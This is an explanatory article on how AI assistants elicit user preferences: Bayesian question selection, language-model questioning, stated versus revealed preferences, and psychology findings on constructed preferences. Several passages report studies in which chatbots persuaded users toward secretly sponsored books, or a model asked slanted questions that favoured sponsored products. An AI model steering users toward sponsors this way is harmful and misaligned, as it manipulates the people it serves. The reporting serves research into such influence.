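# How AI Assistants Can Learn What Users Want Without Changing It

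## What it means to learn a preference without changing it

People ask AI assistants which laptop to buy, which book to read and which hotel to book. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45 per cent of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. To recommend anything useful, an assistant has to find out what the person wants. Doing this through questions, observed choices or ratings is called preference elicitation. But the assistant's questions, shortlist and wording can also change what the person chooses, and sometimes what she wants.

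A student asks an assistant to help her choose a laptop. She cares about price, weight and battery life. Two laptops fit her budget. One is cheaper, and its maker advertises ten hours of battery life. The other is much lighter and runs for nine hours.

### Preferences and how an assistant finds them

A preference is a person's ranking of options, or the weights on the options' features that produce the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they are about value rather than fact, belong to someone, and involve comparing one thing with another. "The battery lasts nine hours" is not a preference because it states a fact, and "I like light laptops" is not one until the student compares lightness with something else.

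Suppose each laptop is scored from 0 to 10 on each feature, with higher scores being better. The cheaper laptop scores 8 for price, 4 for lightness and 8 for battery life; the lighter one scores 5, 9 and 7. The student gives price a weight of 0.3, lightness 0.2 and battery life 0.5. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 7.2 for the cheaper laptop and 6.8 for the lighter one, so she prefers the cheaper one. Few people think in such figures, but the figures make it possible to say exactly what has changed and what has not.

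An assistant can infer these weights from her stated preferences, which are what she says she wants (for instance, that battery life matters most), or from her revealed preferences, which are what her choices imply she wants. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states, but most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

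Both kinds of evidence have known faults. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the phrasing of a question can sway the answer. Choices can be ambiguous. If the student buys the heavy laptop, she may not mind the weight, or she may never have looked it up. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showing that an observer cannot work out both what a person prefers and how rationally she pursues it without making assumptions about what counts as rational. Commercial recommender systems, which pick items to show each user, have still relied mostly on past behaviour because it predicted future behaviour better than ratings did.

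Whatever the assistant gathers goes into a user model, its stored or inferred description of one user's preferences. This model can be wrong even when the user's preferences haven't changed. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, shows how in a small simulation. Each artificial customer had fixed weights for three features, which added up to one, and answered a single question honestly. In one example, the catalogue held two pairs of headphones, and the question was whether wearing comfort or battery life mattered more. Two customers answered comfort, but one gave it 0.68 of the total weight, while the other gave it only 0.22 and put 0.68 on a feature the question left out. A program given only the catalogue and the answer recommended the same pair to both. That pair was the better one for the first customer (0.801 against 0.530 on Li's utility scale) but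 the worse one for the second (0.525 against 0.760).

Li then ran 40 more cases, some involving laptops, in which one of two products had a sponsor. A language model picked the sponsored product in 40 per cent of cases after a neutral question, and in 70 per cent after a question that deliberately left out the rival's main strength. Telling the questioner that the platform benefited from one product, while asking it to remain helpful, made no difference. The customers were synthetic, so the result is weak evidence of how often real shops ask slanted questions, but it shows that a question can change the recommendation even when the customer's preference weights are fixed.

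### Four things an assistant can change

An assistant can change the options the user sees, her beliefs about them, the choice she makes, and the weights she puts on features. In the laptop case, changing any one of these is enough to make the student buy the lighter machine.

| What changes | What happens | Cheaper laptop | Lighter laptop | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She compares both on the advertised facts | 7.2 | 6.8 | Cheaper |
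| Options | The assistant leaves the cheaper laptop off its list | not seen | 6.8 | Lighter |
| Beliefs | She learns that the cheaper laptop's battery lasts four hours, which lowers its battery score from 8 to 3 | 4.7 | 6.8 | Lighter |
| Choice | The assistant puts the lighter laptop in her basket and she pays without comparing | 7.2 | 6.8 | Lighter |
| Weights | After a talk about carrying a bag all day, her weights become 0.2 for price, 0.4 for lightness and 0.4 for battery life | 6.4 | 7.4 | Lighter |

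A shop's sales record would show the same purchase in each of the last four rows, but the student undergoes a preference shift only in the last. A preference shift is a change in what she wants, rather than in what she believes or chooses. When she learns about the four-hour battery, her ranking of the two machines flips, and in everyday speech she now "prefers" the lighter one. But she still gives battery life half the total weight, which is why the news matters to her. An assistant that tells her about the battery helps her get what she already wanted, yet a rule against changing people's choices would forbid the assistant from telling her.

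One could try to tell the two cases apart by retracting the information. Suppose the four-hour figure turns out to be a misprint and the battery does last ten hours. If the student goes back to the cheaper laptop, her weights probably haven't changed. If she stays with the lighter one, something besides her belief may have changed.

Even that would be weak evidence if it came from a single purchase, because people do not choose with perfect consistency. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard model in which people are more likely to choose the better option but never certain to. The odds of choosing one item over another grow exponentially with the difference in their value to the user. With totals of 7.2 for the cheaper laptop and 6.8 for the lighter one, and the model's sensitivity parameter set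 to 1, the student would choose the cheaper one about 60 per cent of the time. Her choice could change from one day to the next even if her list, beliefs and weights stayed the same.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions in a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In its example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species, which distorts her beliefs. It might press her into ranking economic needs above environmental protection, which distorts her judgement of what matters. Or she might see the facts clearly, want the forest to stand, and ask the assistant to draft a public comment that then fails to express her position, which distorts only her action. The researchers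 ask whether a change in behaviour leaves the person with a false picture of the world or acting against her own values; they do not treat the change as harmful in itself. By values they mean lasting principles that guide a person across situations. The weight a student puts on battery life is much shallower, and an assistant might well change it without affecting her values.

A change in one of the four can also lead to a change in another over time. Franklin and colleagues describe a loop in which preferences shape behaviour and behaviour gives rise to new preferences. A student who pays for the lighter laptop without comparing options may find after a term that she would never carry a heavy one again. Her choice changed in the shop, and her weights changed months later, when the assistant was no longer involved.

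### Influence and the no-assistant baseline

Influence is the difference between what a person chooses or wants after dealing with the assistant and what she would have chosen or wanted without it. The persuasiveness of the conversation is therefore not enough to show whether the assistant influenced her. If the student would have bought the lighter laptop anyway, the assistant had no influence on her purchase, even if it praised the laptop warmly.

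*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to medical decisions. It compares the conclusion a clinician reaches using an AI image reader with the one she would have reached alone. If she misses a cancer while using the AI but would have found it alone, the AI caused the miss. If she would have missed it either way, her decision was just as wrong, but the AI did not cause the error.

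Researchers cannot observe the same student making the same first-time choice both with and without the assistant, so they randomly assign people to use it or not and compare the groups. The no-assistant baseline is what the same person, or a randomly chosen comparison group, would choose without the assistant's input. Turning this baseline into a working test is a separate problem. A group comparison gives an average, which can hide changes in individual choices. If an assistant moves ten students towards the lighter laptop and ten others away from it, the sales totals stay the same.

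It is also unclear what "without the assistant" should mean. The student might have used a search engine whose top results are advertisements, gone to a shop with a salesman on commission, or asked nobody and bought the same brand as before. Suppose the salesman would also have sold her the lighter laptop, but on her own she would have bought the cheaper one. Then the assistant changed her purchase compared with no help, but not compared with the shop.

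The measured effect of a chatbot's persuasion in Salvi and colleagues' experiments ranges from about 34 to 41 percentage points, depending on the baseline. The researchers asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to take sponsored titles, 61.2 per cent did. Because the sponsorship was random, it was unrelated to anyone's taste, and about 20 per cent of people would be expected to pick a sponsored book with no promotion at all. Compared with that baseline, the persuading chatbot added about 41 points. The difference is 39 points compared with a search page, where people picked sponsored books 22.4 per cent of the time, but the search page also moved sponsored titles up its results, as commercial ones do. It is 34 points compared with a chatbot that put sponsored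 books first and described them neutrally, where the figure was 26.8 per cent.

The comparison with search is the relevant one for a bookseller deciding whether to replace its search page with a persuading chatbot. The comparison with the neutral chatbot separates the effect of the instruction to persuade from that of the chat format. The effect is large in every comparison in this experiment, but a smaller one could easily fail to reach statistical significance, as the 4.4-point difference between the neutral chatbot and the search page did.

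Choosing a baseline is even harder when measuring what people want. Carroll and colleagues consider three for recommender systems. An analyst could compare users with their own initial preferences, but people change their minds without any recommender, and penalizing a system for every change would give it an incentive to keep its users as they were. The ideal comparison would be with a user who could see and weigh everything on offer, but no such user exists. They settle on a recommender that shows items at random, as an approximation to having none. In their simulation, preferences drifted even under the random recommender, and in the opposite direction from where ordinary recommenders pushed them, so using only starting preferences as the baseline would have given a misleading picture of the ordinary recommenders' effects. For the student, the equivalent would be a website that displays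 laptops in random order. This would remove the assistant's selection but not every influence on her, because she would still see some laptops before others.

Asking users how they liked the assistant cannot replace any of these comparisons. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, participants' decisions changed while their evaluations of the AI stayed much the same. Those who received advice that drew on their context reported feeling more influenced, but noticing the influence did not seem to help them resist it. Nor can people infer from feeling influenced what they would have chosen otherwise.

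### Learning from the same conversation

Learning a preference without changing it is hard mainly because the assistant learns what the user wants through the same conversation that may be changing it. Suppose it asks the student whether she will carry the laptop every day, and she says yes and picks the lighter machine. Lightness may always have mattered to her and the question gave her a chance to say so, or the question may have made it matter more than before. The transcript is the same in both cases. The assistant records that she values lightness, shows her more light laptops, and treats her next choice as confirmation.

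Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sketch this formally. They track the state of the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs as separate quantities, and let all three depend at each step on what the AI does and on how it presents information or asks for input. The system can't observe the preferences and beliefs directly, so it has to infer them from behaviour, feedback and language, all of which its own earlier actions helped to produce. The sketch contains no measurements of real users, but it shows why collecting more data from the same conversations need not solve the problem, because each new answer comes from a person whom the earlier exchanges may already have changed. Sharma and colleagues met this problem in practice. A transcript seldom shows what the user valued or what she later did, so they mostly rated conversations for their potential to distort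 a user's beliefs, values or actions.

The student may also have had no settled ranking to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that can close in only one way, for instance once she has looked up the facts or thought the matter through, from gaps that could close in several. If her gap can close in only one way, a good question helps her discover an answer that was already fixed. If it could close in several, the question may help determine which laptop she comes to prefer, and the assistant then records a constructed preference, one that formed while she was answering.

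## How assistants ask questions and infer preferences

The standard way to elicit preferences assumes that users already have them and that the assistant has to estimate them. The assistant starts with a guess about what kind of person the user is, asks a question, revises the guess based on the answer, and makes a recommendation when more questions would not help. Decision analysts used such methods decades before language models existed. Newer systems keep much of this structure but use a language model to write the questions and read the replies.

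### The standard procedure

Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, set out the procedure for recommender systems. It has five steps:

1. The assistant gives a probability to every kind of user it might meet, where a kind of user means a particular set of weights on the options' features. These starting probabilities, called the prior, usually come from data on earlier users.
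2. It adopts a response model, which states how likely each kind of user is to give each possible answer.
3. It asks the question whose answer should, on average, improve its recommendation the most.
4. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
5. It recommends the option with the highest expected value to the user, or goes back to step 3.

Suppose a shop sells two laptops, one cheaper and one with longer battery life, and has two kinds of customer. Price-first customers care most about price, and battery-first customers care most about battery life. The assistant knows nothing about a new customer, so it gives each kind a probability of 0.5. It then asks her which laptop she would rather have.

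| Kind of customer | Value of cheaper laptop | Value of longer-lasting laptop | Chance of answering "the cheaper one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-first | 7.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Battery-first | 5.3 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

The chances in the last column come from the values in the other two, by way of the response model. The usual choice is the logit model, also known as the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two options. If u(A) and u(B) are the values of two options to the user, the probability that she names A is

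P(A) = exp(u(A)/τ) ÷ (exp(u(A)/τ) + exp(u(B)/τ))

The number τ sets how erratic her answers are. When it is close to zero, she almost always names the option she values more, and when it is very large, she names each option about half the time. With τ at 2, a price-first customer names the cheaper laptop about 80 per cent of the time and a battery-first customer about 30 per cent of the time. With τ at 1, the same formula gave the student a 60 per cent chance of choosing the laptop she preferred.

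Now the customer answers "the cheaper one". Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she is price-first:

P(price-first | answer) = P(answer | price-first) × P(price-first) ÷ P(answer)

The numerator is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. The overall probability that she names the cheaper laptop is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.55. Dividing 0.40 by 0.55 shows that her answer has raised the probability that she puts price first from 0.5 to 0.73. Had she said "the longer-lasting one", it would have fallen to 0.22. The assistant still isn't certain, because three in ten customers who put battery life first would also have named the cheaper laptop.

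With only two laptops in stock, the assistant could take her at her word. The arithmetic helps when the assistant has to use one answer to choose among hundreds of laptops, or when her answers to several questions favor different laptops.

### Choosing the question

Vendrov and colleagues choose questions by their expected value of information (EVOI), which is the amount by which the answer should improve the recommendation:

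EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) × V(r) − V(0)

V(0) is the expected value to the user of the best recommendation the assistant could make now. V(r) is the expected value to her of the best recommendation it could make after she gives answer r. The sum is over all the answers she might give to question q.

Before asking anything, the assistant expects the cheaper laptop to be worth 6.55 to the customer and the longer-lasting one 6.0, so it would recommend the cheaper one. If she says "the cheaper one", the recommendation stays the same and she gains nothing from the question. If she says "the longer-lasting one", the expected values become 5.86 for the cheaper laptop and 6.56 for the longer-lasting one, so the recommendation switches and she is better off by 0.70 on average. She gives that answer with probability 0.45, so the question is worth 0.45 × 0.70, or about 0.32. Knowing for certain which kind of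 customer she is would be worth 0.85.

The assistant can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. Suppose she has said "the cheaper one" and the assistant considers asking about a second, similar pair of laptops. A contrary answer would lower the probability of price-first from 0.73 to 0.43, but the cheaper laptop remains the better recommendation as long as that probability is above 0.38. Neither answer could change the recommendation, so the second question has zero value under this calculation. However, the calculation looks only one question ahead, and two contrary answers in a row would lower the probability to 0.18 and change the recommendation. Looking several questions ahead would catch such cases, but it takes far more computation.

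Many systems use a different measure, expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by Lindley. It measures how much an answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the user, whether or not the recommendation changes. By this measure, the second laptop question is nearly as good as the first, because it should remove 0.16 bits of uncertainty and the first should remove 0.19. Vendrov and colleagues object that often only a small part of what an assistant could learn about a user matters to the decision. However, information gain is often easier to compute. Handa and colleagues' system OPEN, from *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), describes options by ten features, shows the user two options with two features each, and picks the pair it expects to provide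 the most information.

An assistant cannot work out the EVOI of every possible comparison in a catalogue of millions of items. Vendrov and colleagues avoid this calculation by searching over imaginary items whose features can take any value, then substituting the nearest real ones. An older shortcut, by Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), starts with any set of items as the question, works out what the assistant would recommend after each possible answer, and asks about those items instead. If users always name their favourite, this swap never makes the question less valuable. A good question may therefore consist of items the assistant is already inclined to recommend, so the user sees a shortlist while answering it.

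### Letting a language model ask

The procedure needs a list of features and a fixed form of question. If a customer says she mostly works on trains, her remark is useful evidence about her needs for battery life, weight and perhaps screen glare, but it does not answer a comparison question. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model ask the questions and interpret such replies, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to ask whatever would reveal the most. They then gave it the finished conversation and asked how likely the person was to say yes to each of a set of new cases. GPT-4 did not explicitly calculate the value of information, so the quality of the questions depended on its judgement.

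The researchers recruited 388 people, and each used one method of conveying preferences for up to five minutes. The three tasks were to say which of 16 online articles they would like to read, in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which of 54 strings of text looked like valid email addresses. The last task tests beliefs about a format more than preferences. GPT-4 asked some participants open-ended questions and others yes-or-no questions, and gave a third group invented examples to judge. A comparison group wrote a description of their preferences without help. In the article task, two further groups labelled real articles.

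Open-ended questions led to better predictions than any approach without generated questions in the article and email tasks, and did about as well as written descriptions in the moral task. The score measured how far predictions had improved at each minute, so it rewarded speed. After the full five minutes, predictions based on generated questions were usually still more accurate, but fewer of the differences were statistically significant. The main advantage of generated questions may be producing a decent description sooner. People also found answering questions no more tiring than writing a description, and often less tiring.

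One problem with written descriptions was that people overrated them. Participants in the article task rated the coverage of their own descriptions at an average of 5.3 on a seven-point scale, but only 3.9 after seeing the test articles. One person in the email task wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu.

Free-form questioning can stay on one topic for too long. When Li and colleagues tried a smaller model, Mixtral, its questions tended to focus on the first interest a user mentioned. One participant said he loved post-apocalyptic fiction and received more than ten questions about it. When he asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral produced a question about whether he had read about running as preparation for emergencies. Such questions would score low in an EVOI calculation, because by then another answer about the apocalypse would barely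 affect which articles to recommend.

Language models can also give an answer the wrong weight. One participant told the chatbot that an address did not need a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted an address that had one there. GPT-4o, which the researchers tried as an alternative predictor, took the first answer too literally and predicted that he would reject the address. According to *BED-LLM* (2025), when earlier answers are simply left in the conversation, the model's estimates are often inconsistent with them. In *BayesBench* (2026), models could infer a viewer's type from film ratings, even with the titles and genres hidden, but they did not reliably use this to predict further ratings accurately.

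Developers have responded in two ways: by training models to ask better questions, and by keeping the probabilities outside the language model.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google (2025) trained a small model, Gemma, to ask people about their taste in films. They started with complete profiles of film viewers, which a language model had written from each viewer's ratings. Another model, Gemini 2.0, sorted the facts in each profile from general, such as favourite genres, to specific, such as favourite directors, and wrote a question to draw out each fact. The researchers then deleted the facts one at a time, the most specific first, until the profile was empty. After each deletion, they used the remaining profile to train Gemma to ask the question that would restore the missing fact. Starting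 from an empty profile, the trained model asked about genre and decade first, then directors and tone, and finally details such as special effects.

In the test, the model asked a simulated viewer up to ten questions, and the researchers compared the profile it built with the real one. Training raised the score on ROUGE, a measure of overlapping wording, from 0.40 to 0.68, and on BLEU, a similar measure, from 0.28 to 0.49. These are large gains in reproducing the profile's text, but part of them may come from learning which headings such profiles contain. The scores also don't measure whether anyone would get better film recommendations.

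*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends investment portfolios and keeps the probabilities outside the language model. It stores 200 candidate sets of weights, each with a probability, and draws its prior from a US survey of investors. After every answer, it shifts probability towards the candidates that fit, much as the laptop assistant did with two kinds of customer. It picks questions mainly by how much they should reduce uncertainty about the customer's ranking of the portfolios. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, puts the chosen question into words and converts free-text replies into evidence about the weights. Customers may have to compare two portfolios, say which of two priorities matters more, or state a firm limit on risk. GUIDE can also add a feature to its list during the conversation.

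The researchers tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, all played by another language model with a hidden set of weights. They ran 50 simulations of 15 turns for each investor, with 75 portfolios to choose from. They measured regret, the gap in value between the best portfolio for the investor and the one the system recommended. They compared GUIDE with OPEN and with PEBOL, an earlier system that asks yes-or-no questions.

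| System | Regret at turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE with comparisons only, no survey prior and no added features | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| GUIDE with comparisons only | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| GUIDE with all question types | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

GUIDE's variety of question types contributed little to its good early performance. A version limited to portfolio comparisons was almost as good at turn 5 and clearly better at turn 15. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a late question of a rarely used type can disturb an estimate that was already good, and they note that GUIDE would normally have stopped by then. Adding the survey prior alone made no difference to the first recommendation (regret was 0.444), so the early gain came from letting GUIDE add features, or from the two together.

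The lead over OPEN and PEBOL is harder to interpret because those two used a smaller language model, GPT-5.4 mini. The simulated investors also valued portfolios by adding up weighted features, as GUIDE assumes, and real investors may not value them this way. The researchers leave tests on people to future work.

### Telling an assistant or showing it

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared stated with revealed preferences in an experiment with real money. The 267 subjects each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a sure sum against a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar problems, and could consult their earlier choices while writing. Finally, they each made 13 new choices themselves. For each subject, the researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the first 13 choices and another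 copy only the instructions, then counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted correctly.

Subjects had a reason to take both tasks seriously, because the AI's picks could decide their bonus. They did not know that the researchers would use their last 13 choices to score the AI, so they had one less reason to make those choices match their own instructions.

The copy of Claude that saw past choices correctly predicted 74 per cent of the new ones, and the copy that saw the written instructions predicted 71 per cent. The difference is statistically significant but small. A copy with no information about the subject scored 65 per cent, so seeing the choices raised accuracy by nine percentage points and seeing the instructions raised it by six.

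Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from difficult problems or from problems designed to expose departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better, brought the score to only 68 per cent. The value-of-information formula would predict this, since a question that nearly everyone answers the same way reveals little about any one person.

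Claude predicted the subjects' new choices about as well as a standard economic model that describes each subject by her aversion to risk and uses the logit rule for her errors. Claude predicted 74 per cent of the choices and the model predicted 75 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to the difficulty of writing instructions. When Claude wrote instructions from the same 13 choices, a fresh copy of Claude using them scored 73 per cent, so written instructions can convey almost all the information in the choices. But Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and the subjects' only 239, so some of the gap may reflect effort more than ability. The gap was smaller among subjects who were more patient or more comfortable with AI.

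Results varied widely between people. Past choices predicted decisions better for 46 per cent of subjects, written instructions did so for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Choices helped most with people whose decisions violated expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. For example, someone might choose a sure sum over a gamble, but prefer the gamble once the chances of winning in both options are reduced by the same factor. Subjects who never violated the theory were about equally predictable from either source. Each additional violation lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the instructions and 2.6 points for the choices.

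Subjects could not reliably tell which method suited them. The researchers asked each subject to pick one of the two copies to act for her. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent picked the more accurate copy, which is not significantly better than chance. Most chose sincerely, since 82 per cent picked a copy they expected to do at least as well as the other. An assistant therefore can't rely on the user to tell it whether to go by what she says or what she has done.

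Ellis and Huang's main results held when they replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, but the two models handled conflicting evidence differently. When the choices favoured one lottery and the instructions favoured the other, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 followed them 49 per cent of the time. Two assistants with the same information about a user could therefore give her different recommendations.

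Users' choices are sometimes a worse guide to their preferences than their words. In Li and colleagues' article task, labelling real articles did worse than answering open-ended questions. A few labelled articles don't cover most of a reader's interests, whereas choices in 13 lotteries probably reveal much of her attitude to small gambles. The new lottery problems also closely resembled the old ones, which favours past choices as evidence.

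### The assumption of a fixed preference

All these methods assume that the preference stays the same while the assistant measures it. In the Bayesian procedure, Vendrov and colleagues build this assumption into the response model, where each answer depends only on the question and one fixed set of weights, so earlier questions don't affect later answers. This lets the assistant apply Bayes' rule to one answer after another. If a question about batteries makes the customer care more about batteries, the assistant will count her reply as evidence that she put batteries first all along.

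Recent tests of language models often rely on the same assumption, that the user's preferences stay fixed. A flight-booking task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) holds the traveller's preference constant over five rounds of recommendations. In a similar task in *Value of Information* (2026), the user's opening message includes "My preferences are fixed; infer them and choose." The simulated film viewers and investors answered from a profile or weights that no question could alter, so those experiments could not have detected a preference shift. Ellis and Huang used real people, but their scores also depend on each subject's attitude to risk staying the same from the first 13 choices to the last, with the writing task in between.

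Asking questions can also change how people treat a recommendation, even if it doesn't change their preferences. In an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that those who had answered clarifying questions were more satisfied with the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones.

Li and colleagues checked whether their chatbot had shifted people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering GPT-4's questions with the share who said yes after writing a description of their preferences, and saw no sign of an effect. But they compared group averages, with about 20 to 30 people for each method in each task, so they could have missed small shifts or shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out. The comparison group had also just spent up to five minutes writing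 about their preferences, so at most the result suggests that GPT-4's questions shifted preferences no more than writing did. It doesn't show how either group would have answered without being asked anything first.

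## How asking a question can change the answer

Since the 1970s, psychologists have collected evidence that people often have no fixed sense of how much each feature of a choice matters to them, and instead work out an answer from the options and wording in front of them. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) contrast this view with economists' traditional assumption that preferences exist before anyone asks about them. Most researchers, they write, take a middle position in which people construct their preferences when they are new to a kind of product. Someone who buys a laptop every five years may be new to laptops each time.

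### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If people simply looked up their preferences, the form of the question would not matter, and a person who would rather play bet A than bet B would also ask a higher price for A. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that had nearly equal average payouts. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

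In the first experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets, each with a safer bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play. They chose the safer bet about half the time. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. 127 of the students (73 per cent) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Economists and psychologists call this a preference reversal.

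Two more experiments changed the type of price and the stakes. The last two columns of the table follow from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

| Students | Stakes | Price requested | Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Imaginary | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Imaginary | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
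| 14 | Real money | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

The 14 students in the last experiment had good reason to answer carefully. They played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They answered each question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final one. The selling procedure also rewarded honest prices. A spin of the wheel produced an offer, and the student sold the bet if the offer matched or beat his price and played it otherwise. Six of the 14 still reversed at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes.

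Indifference between the bets does not explain the reversals. Students in the first experiment rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4, and the average was about the same when they later reversed (3.10) as when they did not (3.06). Neither do random mistakes explain the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which each student truly prefers one bet and sometimes reports the other by mistake. For the model to fit the results, the share of students who prefer the safer bet, multiplied by the share who prefer the long shot, would have to be about 0.3, which is impossible because two shares that add up to one cannot have a product above 0.25.

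Their explanation is that people price a bet by starting with the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little, but have no such starting point when choosing between two bets. The second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more students priced the long shot higher, but the size of the prize did not affect which bet they chose. One student said that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points on offer when bidding, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

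Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter showed how he could repeatedly take money from them. He could sell them the long shot at their own high price, swap it for the safer bet they preferred, and then buy that bet back at their lower price. Two refused to change anything. The other nine gave more consistent answers, but the experimenter had argued them into it, so their new answers are poor evidence of what they wanted before the interview.

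In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists Grether and Plott repeated the experiment with several changes of method. The reversals persisted through every change, according to Collins and James (2015). Real payments even seemed to make reversals more common, although that comparison depends on a disputed way of counting them. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that casino patrons in Las Vegas also reversed their preferences, with losing bets as well as winning ones.

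An assistant that asks "Which would you rather have?" may learn a different ranking from one that asks "What would you pay for each?" Tests of prediction can easily miss this difference. Ellis and Huang used choices between lotteries both to inform Claude and to score it, so any bias from the choice format affected both the information Claude received and the answers used to score it.

### Arbitrary prices and swapped choices

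In the gambling experiments, the prize is at least relevant to the value of the bet. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) used irrelevant starting points, or anchors, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. In the best-known version, participants say whether they would buy a product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then state the most they would pay. Across six experiments, arbitrary anchors strongly influenced the first prices people put on familiar products and simple experiences.

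People then set later prices sensibly relative to the first. They named higher prices for a better product or a larger amount, so their prices looked as if they came from stable preferences. An assistant that checks a user's answers against each other could therefore miss the anchor's effect. If it opens with "Would you spend $1,500?", the user's maximum prices for five laptops may all be too high and still be consistent. Raising every price doesn't necessarily change which laptop she likes best, but it can change which price range the assistant searches and whether she buys anything.

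People sometimes don't know whether they would enjoy something. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people didn't know whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

Other experiments test whether people notice when a researcher changes an answer they have already given. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to pick the more attractive face in each of a series of pairs, and after some choices secretly gave them the face they had turned down. Participants failed to notice conspicuous swaps and gave reasons for choices they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Johansson said that interviews afterwards confirmed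 that participants had missed the swap and were not just too shy to mention it.

Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and picked one. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers sampled their supposed choice again and explained it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

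Choice blindness is weaker evidence for constructed preferences than the reversals are. A person can have a real preference for one jam and still miss a swap because she trusts the label or isn't paying attention. But the experiments do undermine the reason she gives afterwards, because she is explaining a choice she never made. Similarly, if an assistant summarises a conversation with "You said weight matters most to you, is that right?", the user may say yes, and even explain why, when the summary is wrong.

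### Do people discover preferences they already had?

Charles Plott, Grether's co-author, gave the main economic reply in 1996, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have stable preferences but have to find out what they are. Their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive, but with practice, real consequences and feedback, their choices become stable and reflect what they wanted all along. If he is right, a reversal in a one-hour experiment shows that the person is inexperienced, not that they have no preference.

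Some results fit this account. Collins and James report that Cox and Grether made reversals less common in 1996. When experimenters collected selling prices through auctions, the reversals were as large as usual at the start, but their size in dollars fell significantly by the end. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals ran about equally in both directions, as they would if people had settled preferences and made ordinary mistakes.

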